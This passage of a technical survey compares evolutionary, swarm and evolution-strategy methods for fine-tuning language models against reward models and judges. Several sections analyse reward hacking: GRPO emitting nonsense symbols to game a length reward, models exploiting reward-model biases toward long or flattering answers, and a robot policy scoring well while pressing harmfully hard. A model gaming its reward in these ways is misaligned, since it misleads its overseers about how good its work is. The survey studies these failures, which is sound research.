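| Old velocity | 0.2 × (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.04, 0.04) |
| Personal best | 0.3 × (0.1, −0.1) | (0.03, −0.03) |
| Global best | 0.4 × (0.5, −0.5) | (0.20, −0.20) |
| Global worst | −0.1 × (−0.3, −0.3) | (0.03, 0.03) |
| New velocity | sum | (0.22, −0.16) |

Half of the new velocity is (0.11, −0.08), so C moves to (0.51, 0.52). The algorithm then scores C there and updates the records if the new location is better than C's personal best or the global best, or worse than the global worst. The real search applies the same arithmetic to every weight in the adapter.

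After each round, the step length shrinks by 5%, so by round 50 it is about 8% of its original size. If a particle has not improved on its personal best for five rounds, the algorithm moves it back to that position and sets its velocity to zero. The search returns the global best after 50 rounds, or earlier if the global best has not changed for ten rounds.

The formula uses scores only to determine which locations count as best and worst, so adding a constant to every score has no effect on the search. However, a location that the reward model overrates can become the global best and attract all 20 particles until one of them finds a location that scores higher.

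### Reward-model scores on new instructions

In the reward-model experiment, Feng and colleagues compared the winner with the results of several other ways of combining the ten adapters, including a simplified version of Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary merging that used the reward model as fitness. They also tested two gradient methods, PPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation). DPO trains a model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The table gives average scores on the test instructions.

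| Method | General | Favours long | Favours short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single adapter | 0.562 | 0.642 | 0.490 |
| Average of all ten | 0.612 | 0.572 | 0.540 |
| Evolutionary merging | 0.607 | 0.570 | 0.536 |
| PPO | 0.574 | 0.641 | 0.527 |
| DPO | 0.617 | 0.682 | 0.599 |
| Model Swarms | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.639 |

On the general reward model, Model Swarms leads DPO by only 0.004, which is effectively a tie because the Model Swarms result is the best of at least 200 runs. PPO scored 0.628 on the 200 search instructions and 0.054 lower on the new ones. It may have had too few prompts to learn from, and the comparison is little evidence of how PPO would perform with a normal number.

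The leads on the other two scores are much larger, but those scores partly reward a simple property, response length. The main text describes them as coming from two trained reward models, one verbose and one concise, while the appendix says each is the average of the general score and a percentile for the response's length. If the verbose winner's general score stayed near 0.62, its length percentile would have to be about 0.92 to give an average of 0.77. The search was evidently good at finding adapters that write at the requested length.

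These scores measure how well a winner's advantage carries over to new prompts. They still come from the scoring method that guided the search, so they do not show whether people would agree.

### Human judgements of the winners

A separate experiment did collect human judgments, although its fitness function was not a reward model trained on comparisons. Thirteen researchers nominated 16 topics that interested them, such as electric vehicles and PhD applications. For each topic, Gemini, a Google language model, wrote 25 instructions for the search and 25 for testing. Gemini also rated each response from 1 to 10, and a candidate's fitness was its average rating. The researchers then compared test responses from before and after the search.

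They preferred the new responses in 70.8% of comparisons on average. The rate was 96% for the two most successful topics and 44% for electric vehicles, where 28% were ties and 28% losses. Gemini's ratings rose by an average of 17.6%, and scores from a separate fact-checking tool rose by 17.0%. This is better evidence of true quality than any of the reward-model scores, but the comparison was only with the initial adapters, so it cannot show that the search does better than gradient training with the same judge.

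The judge was a poor guide to which topics had improved most. Its average rating rose most for PhD applications, by 1.36 points, and people preferred the new responses there 64% of the time. It rose least for Asian food, by 0.92 points, but people preferred the new responses there 88% of the time. Across all 16 topics, the correlation between the judge's gain and the human win rate comes to about zero. With only 25 comparisons per topic and similar gains across topics, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

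### The starting pool

Feng and colleagues tested how much the search depends on variety by starting it with ten different adapters, or with fewer adapters and several copies of each. Across five benchmark datasets, starting with ten different adapters gave results 35.3% better than starting with ten copies of one.

Every term in the Model Swarms update formula comes from a difference between two locations, so ten identical copies can never move. Even with ten different adapters, the swarm can only reach weighted sums of the originals, with weights that add up to 1, though some can be negative. Model Swarms has no mutation to take it outside this set, whereas GENOME's random changes can. This restriction also limits how strange a candidate can become, which may offer some protection against text that the reward model has never seen.

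In searches on four benchmark datasets, 89.6% of the winning particles had not started with the highest score, and 56.9% had started in the bottom half. Feng and colleagues describe these particles as diamonds in the rough. If starting rank made no difference, 95% of the winners in a population of 20 would have started somewhere other than first, and half would have started in the bottom half. The results are close to those figures, so the initial score did little to predict which particle would win. The winner may also have gained much of its final quality from the other particles, since they all move towards the same global best.

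Weak adapters are still useful when combined. When Feng and colleagues removed the best starting adapter, a search over the other nine found a model that beat the removed adapter by an average of 35.4% on four datasets.

### Later searches that use reward models

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B over 50 generations. In each generation, every candidate answered the same 256 prompts. A reward model scored helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measured honesty. The search kept the three scores separate and favoured candidates that no other candidate matched or beat on all three. It also stored a varied archive of adapters alongside the population.

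EvoPref's gain in quality was small. Its median accuracy on RewardBench was 75.5%, against 75.0% for ORPO, a gradient method that trains directly on preference pairs. The share of safe responses rose from 89.7% to 91.2%, but the search and the test both used Llama Guard to measure safety. The 100 honesty questions used in the search were also among the 817 in the final evaluation. The clearest benefit was variety. EvoPref passed a 60% accuracy threshold on 82.5% of the 50 prompt clusters, compared with 70.0% for ORPO. Guo and colleagues did no human evaluation and acknowledge that their reward model and safety classifier are imperfect measures of alignment.

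Other work from 2026 merges models that specialise in different rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates from pairwise comparisons how much a particular user values each reward and uses those values directly as the merging coefficients, so it needs no evolutionary search. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) argues that this direct approach is rarely optimal. Even if a user values helpfulness and harmlessness equally, a harmless request leaves room for a more helpful mix, while a risky one needs more weight on safety. The paper therefore uses evolution to find a merging method that can adjust the mix for each prompt. If a search instead assigns one fixed recipe to each candidate, the recipe with the best average may be wrong for many individual requests.

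In image generation, *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) tunes merging coefficients using reinforcement learning, with a reward for a whole set of images instead of an average of individual image scores. Such a reward can penalise a generator that keeps producing the same good image, a problem that averaging would miss.

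## Perturbing a model's weights with evolution strategies

An evolution strategy starts from a single model and creates variants by adding random noise to its weights, whereas merging can only recombine existing models.

### One update with three perturbations

For each noisy copy n of the model, the algorithm draws a noise vector ε_n with one random number per weight, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies the vector by a noise scale σ, adds the result to the weights θ and scores the copy. After scoring all N copies, it converts the scores to z-scores Z_n and moves the original weights:

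θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n

Here α is the learning rate. The update moves the weights in the direction of a copy's noise if the copy scored above average, and in the opposite direction if it scored below average.

To illustrate one update with the two-adapter example, suppose the strengths start at (0.5, 0.5), with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and the algorithm tries three perturbations.

| Noise | Strengths tested | Proxy score | Z-score | Z-score × noise |
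|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | (0.60, 0.45) | 1.0 | 1.34 | (1.34, −0.67) |
| (0.5, 1.0) | (0.55, 0.60) | 0.8 | −0.27 | (−0.13, −0.27) |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | (0.35, 0.55) | 0.7 | −1.07 | (1.60, −0.53) |

The last column averages (0.94, −0.49). Multiplying by 0.05 gives (0.047, −0.024), so the strengths move to about (0.55, 0.48). The worst copy influenced the first strength most, because it had moved a long way in a bad direction. A genetic algorithm such as GENOME would probably have dropped that copy and made no further use of its score.

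With only three copies, luck plays a large part. Even if the score depended only on the first strength, the second would still change, because three random numbers rarely cancel out.

### Climbing a smoothed score

The algorithm never computes a gradient, yet on average it follows one. The quantity it climbs is the mean score of all possible noisy copies:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

R is the score of one set of weights and E is the average over the noise. To find the gradient, write u for the weights of a noisy copy. J averages R(u) over a normal distribution centred on θ. Moving θ shifts that distribution but leaves the score at each u unchanged, so only the distribution needs differentiating. The derivative of the logarithm of its density with respect to θ is (u − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. This gives

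∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε]

The sum in the update rule is an estimate of the average on the right, apart from the scale of the step.

Averaging over noise flattens narrow peaks more than wide ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose a model has a single weight and its score has two bell-shaped peaks, a hill of height 1 with a standard deviation of 3σ and a spike of height 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1σ. Smoothing multiplies the height of a peak with standard deviation w by w/√(w² + σ²). This lowers the hill to 0.95 and the spike to 0.50, so the hill is now higher. With ten weights and peaks equally wide in all directions, the factor applies ten times, which lowers the hill to 0.59 and the spike to less than a billionth.

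The search should therefore favour weights whose neighbours also score well. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 test of this by Lehman and colleagues, on a network with nearly 167,000 weights. The test compared an evolution strategy with finite differences, a method that estimates the gradient at a single point by changing the weights slightly. The networks that the evolution strategy found kept more of their performance when their weights were perturbed.

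The same reasoning suggests some protection from reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. If one set of weights exploits an error in the score but its neighbours do not, averaging their scores will remove most of the benefit.

### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies with a population of 30 to fine-tune every weight of large language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier evolution strategies for neural networks used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights, and many researchers assumed the approach would fail on large language models.

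Storing 30 noise vectors of that size would take far too much memory, so the program keeps only the random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise from it. It adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the result and then subtracts the noise. Fine-tuning this way takes little more memory than running the model.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A program checks the answer, so the test uses no reward model. The evolution strategy trained each model on 200 puzzles for 500 generations, always with σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, and the test used 2,000 other puzzles. The reinforcement-learning baselines generated the same total number of responses. The table shows percentage accuracy, with the best of five PPO and GRPO variants for each model.

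| Model | Before | Best PPO or GRPO variant | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed the baselines on all seven models, but the baselines' scores depended heavily on the software implementation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one implementation of GRPO reached 13.9% and another 27.8%.

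A 2026 replication reversed the ranking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' evolution-strategy code on two small models and four maths and reasoning tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. The gap was much larger on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%. The evolution strategy's score is close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues reported, so the two papers' results differ mainly in how well GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues reported peak validation accuracy, which tends to be higher than accuracy on a separate test set.

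Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the methods on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The evolution strategy beat GRPO on three of four tasks after 100 generations and on all four after 300, when it scored 78.6% on Countdown to GRPO's 74.5%. Together, the studies support the claim that a population of 30 can work on a billion-parameter model, but not a general claim that the evolution strategy beats GRPO.

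### The conciseness experiment

The evidence on reward hacking comes from a separate experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. The reward was a hand-written formula, not a reward model:

R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|

Training used only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the shortest correct answer. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Its answer key had "No", although the premises imply yes. The formula measures length in characters and doesn't check whether an answer is right. For 3 + 5, any single character earns the maximum reward of 0, while "3 + 5 = 8" has nine characters and earns −8.

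Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, and Qiu and colleagues repeated every run with four random seeds. For GRPO, they set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0 and to ten values from 0.01 to 1. The evolution strategy had no KL penalty.

They tested the trained models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France, with 20 sampled responses to each. The table uses a rescaled reward, where 1 means a response had exactly the target length and 0 means it missed by 2,000 characters.

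| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
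| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. Larger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced such strings, even though nothing in its reward discouraged them. It also earned the highest reward in the table, with about half the KL divergence of the best GRPO setting. Qiu and colleagues excluded the GRPO runs that produced nonsense from these averages.

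Neither method's average reward reached the maximum. A reward of 0.919 corresponds to an average miss of about 160 characters, which is large for a target as short as "Paris". Most of the evolution strategy's responses scored close to 1, so a minority of much longer ones probably account for the average miss.

The sample was also small. The two evolution-strategy settings in the table cover eight runs, all on one model and the same two prompts. None of the eight showed hacking, but that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true hacking rate of up to 31%.

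Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, GRPO explores by sampling each token at random, so a nonsense symbol can appear by chance, receive a high reward and become more probable. An evolution strategy adds noise to the weights instead, and their version decodes greedily, so a nonsense symbol would appear only if it were a noisy copy's most probable token. Second, the weight noise has a smoothing effect, so a hacked model's high score counts for little when models with similar weights score badly. They call their underlying account, in which weight noise smooths out a jagged reward, a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

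A developer could test the two explanations separately by running the evolution strategy with sampled responses. That would keep the smoothing but bring back the random tokens.

### Forgetting and random drift

Abdi and colleagues found that an evolution strategy can weaken a model's other abilities, although the low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment had suggested it might leave them intact. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown performance had almost stopped improving after about 200 generations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They tracked this decline on only one benchmark of older skills.

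Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence and found more mixed results. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, scores rose 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 under GRPO.

Their KL measurements help reconcile this with the earlier result. On the first task alone, the evolution strategy changed the model's answers less than GRPO, by 0.21 nats against 0.38. But its later training also changed answers in other subjects. Training on maths shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Averaged over three seeds, the ratio of off-task to on-task movement was 0.53 for the evolution strategy and 0.23 for GRPO, although the first figure had a standard deviation of 0.41. Hoy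 and colleagues conclude that the low KL divergence of evolution strategies "is not universal". They ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain its smaller effect on other subjects.

They trace the spillover to the luck in each update. Most weights have little effect on any one reward. For a weight with no effect, the z-scores are unrelated to its noise, so each generation moves it by a random amount with variance α²/N. These moves accumulate as a random walk. After T generations, the total change across d such weights has a length of about

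α √(dT/N)

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, a population of 30 and 100 generations per task on a model with about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a weight change of length 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and the measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all of the change was therefore random drift. GRPO reached similar accuracy with changes of length 1.0 and 1.8.

The drift did surprisingly little harm to performance on the tasks themselves. With σ = 0.0015, each noisy copy was already at a distance of about 95 from the original weights, so the method depends on models continuing to work after random changes of that size. Hoy and colleagues also averaged the weights of the two trained models in different proportions. The mixtures performed about as well as the two models, so the drift had not moved the evolved model into a separate region of good solutions.

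According to the formula, quadrupling the population to 120 would halve the drift but require four times as many responses per generation. Stopping earlier also reduces drift. In the sequence of tasks, 300 generations per task badly damaged earlier skills while 100 did not, but the shorter runs learned each task less well.

The drift also affects behaviour that the fitness prompts don't cover. Qiu and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned this way are less likely to lose the base model's ethical guardrails, but neither they nor the two forgetting studies report a test of this. If general knowledge can erode while the reward rises, refusals of dangerous requests could erode too. A later poster by Qiu and colleagues lists overcoming forgetting among the next steps for their method.

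### ESSA

Another way to reduce drift is to search over fewer numbers. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) searches over roughly 2,000 to 4,000 numbers, even for models with billions of weights.

ESSA begins with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a LoRA adapter on example answers. It then applies singular value decomposition to each of the adapter's thin matrices, rewriting the matrix as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by one number, its singular value. ESSA keeps the patterns fixed and changes only the singular values, so it can strengthen or weaken what the adapter already does, much as the two-adapter example adjusts the strengths of whole adapters. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, with four adapted matrices per layer and two thin matrices for each. At rank 8, this gives 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 singular values.

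The search uses CMA-ES, which adjusts the width and shape of its sampling distribution as well as its centre. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, one whose score is far too high gets no more weight than its rank gives it. However, the published pseudocode draws a separate batch of prompts for each candidate. If those batches differ, the arbitrary constant that a reward model adds to its scores for each prompt will add noise to the ranking.

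On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ESSA reached 86.7% accuracy at rank 16, against 82.3% for GRPO training of the same kind of adapter. At rank 8 the gap narrowed to 85.3% against 84.7%. On IFEval, ESSA scored 55.5%, ahead of GRPO's 48.3% and about level with PPO and online DPO, both at 55.9%. GRPO training of all the model's weights reached 69.2%.

ESSA's small search space doesn't fully explain its results. As a control, Korotyshova and colleagues ran GRPO on the same singular values and tested both methods on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. The starting model scored about 42%. ESSA raised this to 72.3% at rank 2, while GRPO scored 42.2%, 32.2%, 48.8% and 51.0% at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16.

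The control has two weaknesses. Both methods ran for eight hours, but ESSA generated 1,080,000 responses, while GRPO generated between 204,800 and 245,760. At every rank, GRPO's best learning rate was the highest of the nine tested, so an even higher rate might have worked better.

Other gradient-free searches in the same space also did well. At rank 16, a plain evolution strategy scored 73.6% on MATH500 and ARS, another method based on random perturbations, scored 75.4%, compared with 70.6% for CMA-ES. Random search reached 63.6% with the same number of responses, 4.6 million. Korotyshova and colleagues kept CMA-ES because it improved faster at the start, but its elaborate adaptation of the distribution was not necessary for the final result.

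### ESSA with learned reward models

Two of ESSA's experiments used reward models trained on human or AI judgements, so they are more relevant to preference-based selection than the length formula is. In one, Korotyshova and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant responses, using ArmoRM as the reward model. The table compares the models at the end of training, at rank 16.

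| Measure | Before | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| Mean response length | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Entropy of the responses | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Change in the adapter, relative to its size | 0 | 2.403 | 4.233 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the figures are in nats, the starting model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 1.9 equally likely tokens. ESSA raised this number to 2.1 and GRPO raised it to 7.2. ESSA also changed the adapter less than GRPO did.

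But GRPO had gained more proxy score, at this rank and at the other two tested. A method that gains less proxy score will usually drift less, so ESSA's smaller drift is weak evidence that it optimizes more safely. A fair comparison would stop both runs at the same proxy score.

Response length, however, rose more under ESSA (19%) than under GRPO (15%), even though GRPO gained more score. Per point of proxy score, ESSA's responses grew by about 108 units of length and GRPO's by about 68. Longer responses are not necessarily worse, and Korotyshova and colleagues see no sign of disproportionate growth, but these results give no reason to think that ESSA exploits a preference for length less than GRPO does. The researchers did not report a human or independent judgement of the responses.

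The other experiment trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. ESSA reached a higher proxy score than GRPO. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training reward, then judged the two models' responses to held-out prompts. Each method won 12% of the comparisons, and the other 76% were ties.

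ESSA's extra proxy score therefore brought no advantage that the judge could detect. The extra score may have come from the reward model's errors, or the real improvement may have been too small for GPT-4o to detect. The comparison also leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't measure how much either method improved the responses.

### Reward queries and running time

An evolution strategy reduces each copy's responses to a whole batch of prompts to one number, so it can need many more responses than policy-gradient training. On IFEval, ESSA made 1,764,000 reward queries, about 14 times GRPO's 122,880. But it made slightly fewer queries than GRPO in the rank-8 comparison on GSM8K, and on HelpSteer2 it made 126,000 to GRPO's 163,840.

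ESSA can still finish sooner because its candidates run independently. On 128 GPUs, it brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 83.5% on MATH500 in 20 minutes, while GRPO took 153. On 16 GPUs, the times were 206 and 394 minutes, so ESSA was only about twice as fast. In each step on 128 GPUs, ESSA generated 32,768 responses in about the time GRPO took to generate 4,096. Korotyshova and colleagues kept GRPO's batch at 512 prompts regardless of the number of GPUs, which left too little work for each GPU. A larger batch might have narrowed the gap.

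Checking a maths answer takes very little compute, and scoring took only 0.3% of ESSA's step time in that experiment. If a large reward model instead needed a twentieth of a second per response on one GPU, the IFEval queries would take about 24 hours for ESSA and under two for GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues acknowledge that a compute-heavy reward model could erase ESSA's time advantage.

### Cheaper noise with EGGROLL

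For a developer who wants to search over all the weights, generating and applying the noise is a large cost of its own. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which replaces each full matrix of noise with the product of two thin ones:

E = (1/√r) A Bᵀ

Here r is the rank, usually a small number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and r = 1, A and B have 4,096 entries each, so EGGROLL draws 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The perturbation has the same structure as a LoRA adapter, but A and B contain random noise rather than trained values.

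A rank-1 perturbation is very restricted because all its rows are multiples of one another. But the update adds up many perturbations, and the sum of N rank-r perturbations can have a rank of up to Nr. With r = 1, a population of at least 4,096 can therefore produce a full-rank change to this matrix in a single update. With the 30 copies that Qiu and colleagues used, each update would have a rank of at most 30, though successive updates would point in different directions.

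Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much accuracy the shortcut loses. If the score changes roughly linearly near the current weights, rank-1 noise adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance for a matrix 4,096 wide, and the increase shrinks as the matrix gets wider. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, evaluates each perturbation once instead of testing it in both directions. Given the same running time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

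Noise that takes less compute to generate makes a search faster, but not necessarily better. When Korotyshova and colleagues compared three methods on Countdown with Qwen2.5-7B, ESSA roughly matched the full-weight method of Qiu and colleagues, and both did better than EGGROLL.

### Whether the lower-hacking claim extends to reward models

Neither forgetting study tested for reward hacking, so neither contradicts the conciseness result. The harder problem is that the length formula and a reward model make different kinds of errors. The formula gives the highest score to nonsense of the right length, while a moderately good reward model would score most such nonsense lower. Its remaining errors would be subtler, such as a small bonus for longer, more confident or more flattering answers.

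Smoothing offers little protection from errors of that kind. Suppose that one direction in weight space makes every answer slightly longer and that, for moderate changes, the reward model's error grows in proportion to the movement. The error can then be written as a·θ, where a is a vector pointing in that direction. Its average over the noisy copies is

E[a·(θ + σε)] = a·θ

because the noise averages to zero. Smoothing leaves the error exactly as it was, and the evolution strategy will climb it as readily as a gradient method would. A wide hill survives smoothing whether it comes from true quality or from a bias in the reward model.

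Greedy decoding has a similar limit. It keeps improbable tokens out of the responses that the search scores, which helps when the hack is a nonsense symbol, but it doesn't prevent overlong or flattering answers because they consist of probable tokens.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrow form of the claim. In one small experiment, an evolution strategy did not produce a crude hack that GRPO sometimes produced, and there are plausible reasons for the difference. For learned reward models, the closest evidence is the HH-RLHF comparison, where the evolution strategy had the higher proxy score but showed no benefit under the independent judge. A proper test would train models with both methods against the same reward model, save them at matching proxy scores, and have people compare their responses.

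## Evolving instructions and programs, and keeping the population diverse

A search can also leave every weight unchanged and vary only text, such as a model's instructions or a program's code. Random mutation works badly on text because changing a few characters usually produces a misspelling or a program that crashes. Recent searches therefore have a language model write the mutations. It can rephrase an instruction or combine parts of two programs, and the result usually still makes sense.

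### Evolving a request while the model answers it

*Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) introduced Darwin, a method that evolves the wording of a user's request. Darwin is a form of decode-time alignment, which steers a model's text as the model writes it, without any training.

Darwin starts with the original request. A language model writes five variants of it, by rephrasing it or adding detail, and begins an answer to each. After every 40 tokens, a reward model scores the unfinished answers. Darwin keeps the few that score highest and replaces the others with copies of them, and the language model continues writing. At the end of the cycle, Darwin archives the variants that most often led to high-scoring answers, if they did better than the wording they came from. The next cycle mutates one of the archived variants.

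The reward model always scores an answer against the original request. If a mutation turns a request for a story about cats into one about dogs, the dog story should score badly, so Darwin needs no separate check on the mutated requests. The early scores may be unreliable, though, because reward models are normally trained on comparisons of complete responses, not 40-token fragments.

Hung and colleagues tested Darwin on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table shows percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each search used 15 answers per question.

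| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 25.3 | 26.0 | not given |
| Best-of-15 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 2,023 |
| Mutation, then best-of-15 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 2,472 |
| Copying of leading answers, no mutation | 27.2 | 32.6 | 1,715 |
| Darwin (both) | 33.9 | 30.5 | 2,211 |

Darwin beat best-of-15 by 3.2 points on the plain win rate but only 0.6 on the length-controlled one. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the leads were 2.6 and 0.7 points. Most of the advantage therefore came with longer answers. Mutation probably made the answers longer, because more detailed requests tend to get longer answers. Mutation alone raised the plain win rate by 7 points and the length-controlled rate by less than one.

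Darwin also takes more compute than best-of-15 for the same number of answers. At about four characters per token, an answer of 2,211 characters has around 550 tokens, so Darwin scores it about 14 times, whereas best-of-15 scores each answer once. The model must write the variants too. Doubling the number of answers raised Darwin's two win rates to 35.6% and 33.1%, but the main results include no best-of-n run of that size for comparison.

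On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, best-of-15 scored higher with Llama (8.67 against 8.40 out of 10) and Darwin scored higher with Mistral (8.24 against 7.91). Darwin also improved Llama models that had already gone through preference training. For one trained with DPO, the plain win rate was 49.1% with Darwin and 42.0% with best-of-15. Hung and colleagues give no length-controlled figure for that test.

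Darwin starts over with each request, so a successful wording is used only once. A developer who wants a better system would instead evolve an instruction that accompanies every request, and score each candidate on the same set of prompts.

*GEPA* (2025) describes a search over lasting prompts. A language model writes down lessons from the results of trial runs, and the search uses them to revise the prompt. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6%, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. The tests included AIME-2025, a maths competition whose answers a program can check.

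An ordinary reward model would give this kind of search only a score. A generative reward model would suit it better, because the search could also use the model's written reasoning. The model's mistakes would then affect how the search writes new prompts as well as which prompts it keeps.

### People as the fitness function

REvolve, by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), evolves reward functions for a simulated car. GPT-4 writes each candidate as a short Python program that scores the car's behaviour at each moment by adding up several components, such as a penalty for jerky steering. Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy on this score, and the policy's quality becomes the program's fitness. A mutation changes one component, and a crossover combines the best components of two parents.

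In REvolve, people watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the one with the better driving. An Elo calculation turns their choices into a rating for each policy. REvolve trains no reward model, which could score a new policy without new human comparisons, so only policies that people have watched get a rating.

Direct human judgement was practical because there were few candidates and each took a lot of compute to train. Ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each per generation, which takes less than half an hour per person. Training the generation's 16 policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs. By contrast, a full run of the Model Swarms search over adapters needs scores for about 200,000 responses.

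The evaluators also ticked boxes to show which aspects of the driving were good and which needed work, and GPT-4 received this feedback along with the parent program. A search that uses only ratings would lose this information.

REvolve divides its population into 13 islands, or subpopulations. Parents come from the same island, and candidates occasionally migrate to another one. A new program joins an island if its rating is at least the island's average, so programs that are weaker than the island's best but have useful components can survive.

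A new group of evaluators compared the final policies after seven generations. A human driver scored 1586, REvolve 1575 and a reward function written by experts 1397. Eureka, an earlier method that keeps only the best program in each round, scored 1499 with the same kind of human feedback. Under the usual Elo formula, these ratings imply that people would prefer REvolve's driving to Eureka's about 61% of the time. A version of REvolve that used a hand-written fitness formula instead of human feedback scored 1529. Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds.

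The evolved reward function was less successful in heavier traffic. A policy newly trained with it in that setting scored 0.68 on the hand-written fitness scale, close to the human driver's 0.75, but its episodes lasted an average of 135 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000.

### A learned judge in place of people

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods for improving reward programs, with equal training budgets. In one of them, RDA, fitness is the rating of a learned judge, a vision-language model that is given frames from a video of each policy and rates how fully the policy completed its task.

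The researchers added five simple features to RDA and called the result ERA-U. Its benchmark score was 0.21 higher than RDA's on the four robot-arm tasks used to develop it, and it ranked clearly above RDA in the full comparison of 21 tasks. ERA-S, which is identical except that it selects programs by the benchmark's own score instead of a learned judge, ranked above ERA-U. The learned judge therefore seems to have reduced performance somewhat, but the ranking also used benchmark scores, which gave ERA-S an advantage.

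The benchmark scores were imperfect. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated how well they completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. In another set of tasks, a robot meant to scratch a patient's arm scored well while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

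A learned judge that sees only video may miss such a failure, because images don't show force. The researchers also found that some camera angles had hidden the outcome from the vision-language model, which had rated the clips anyway. They noticed this only when people watched the clips.

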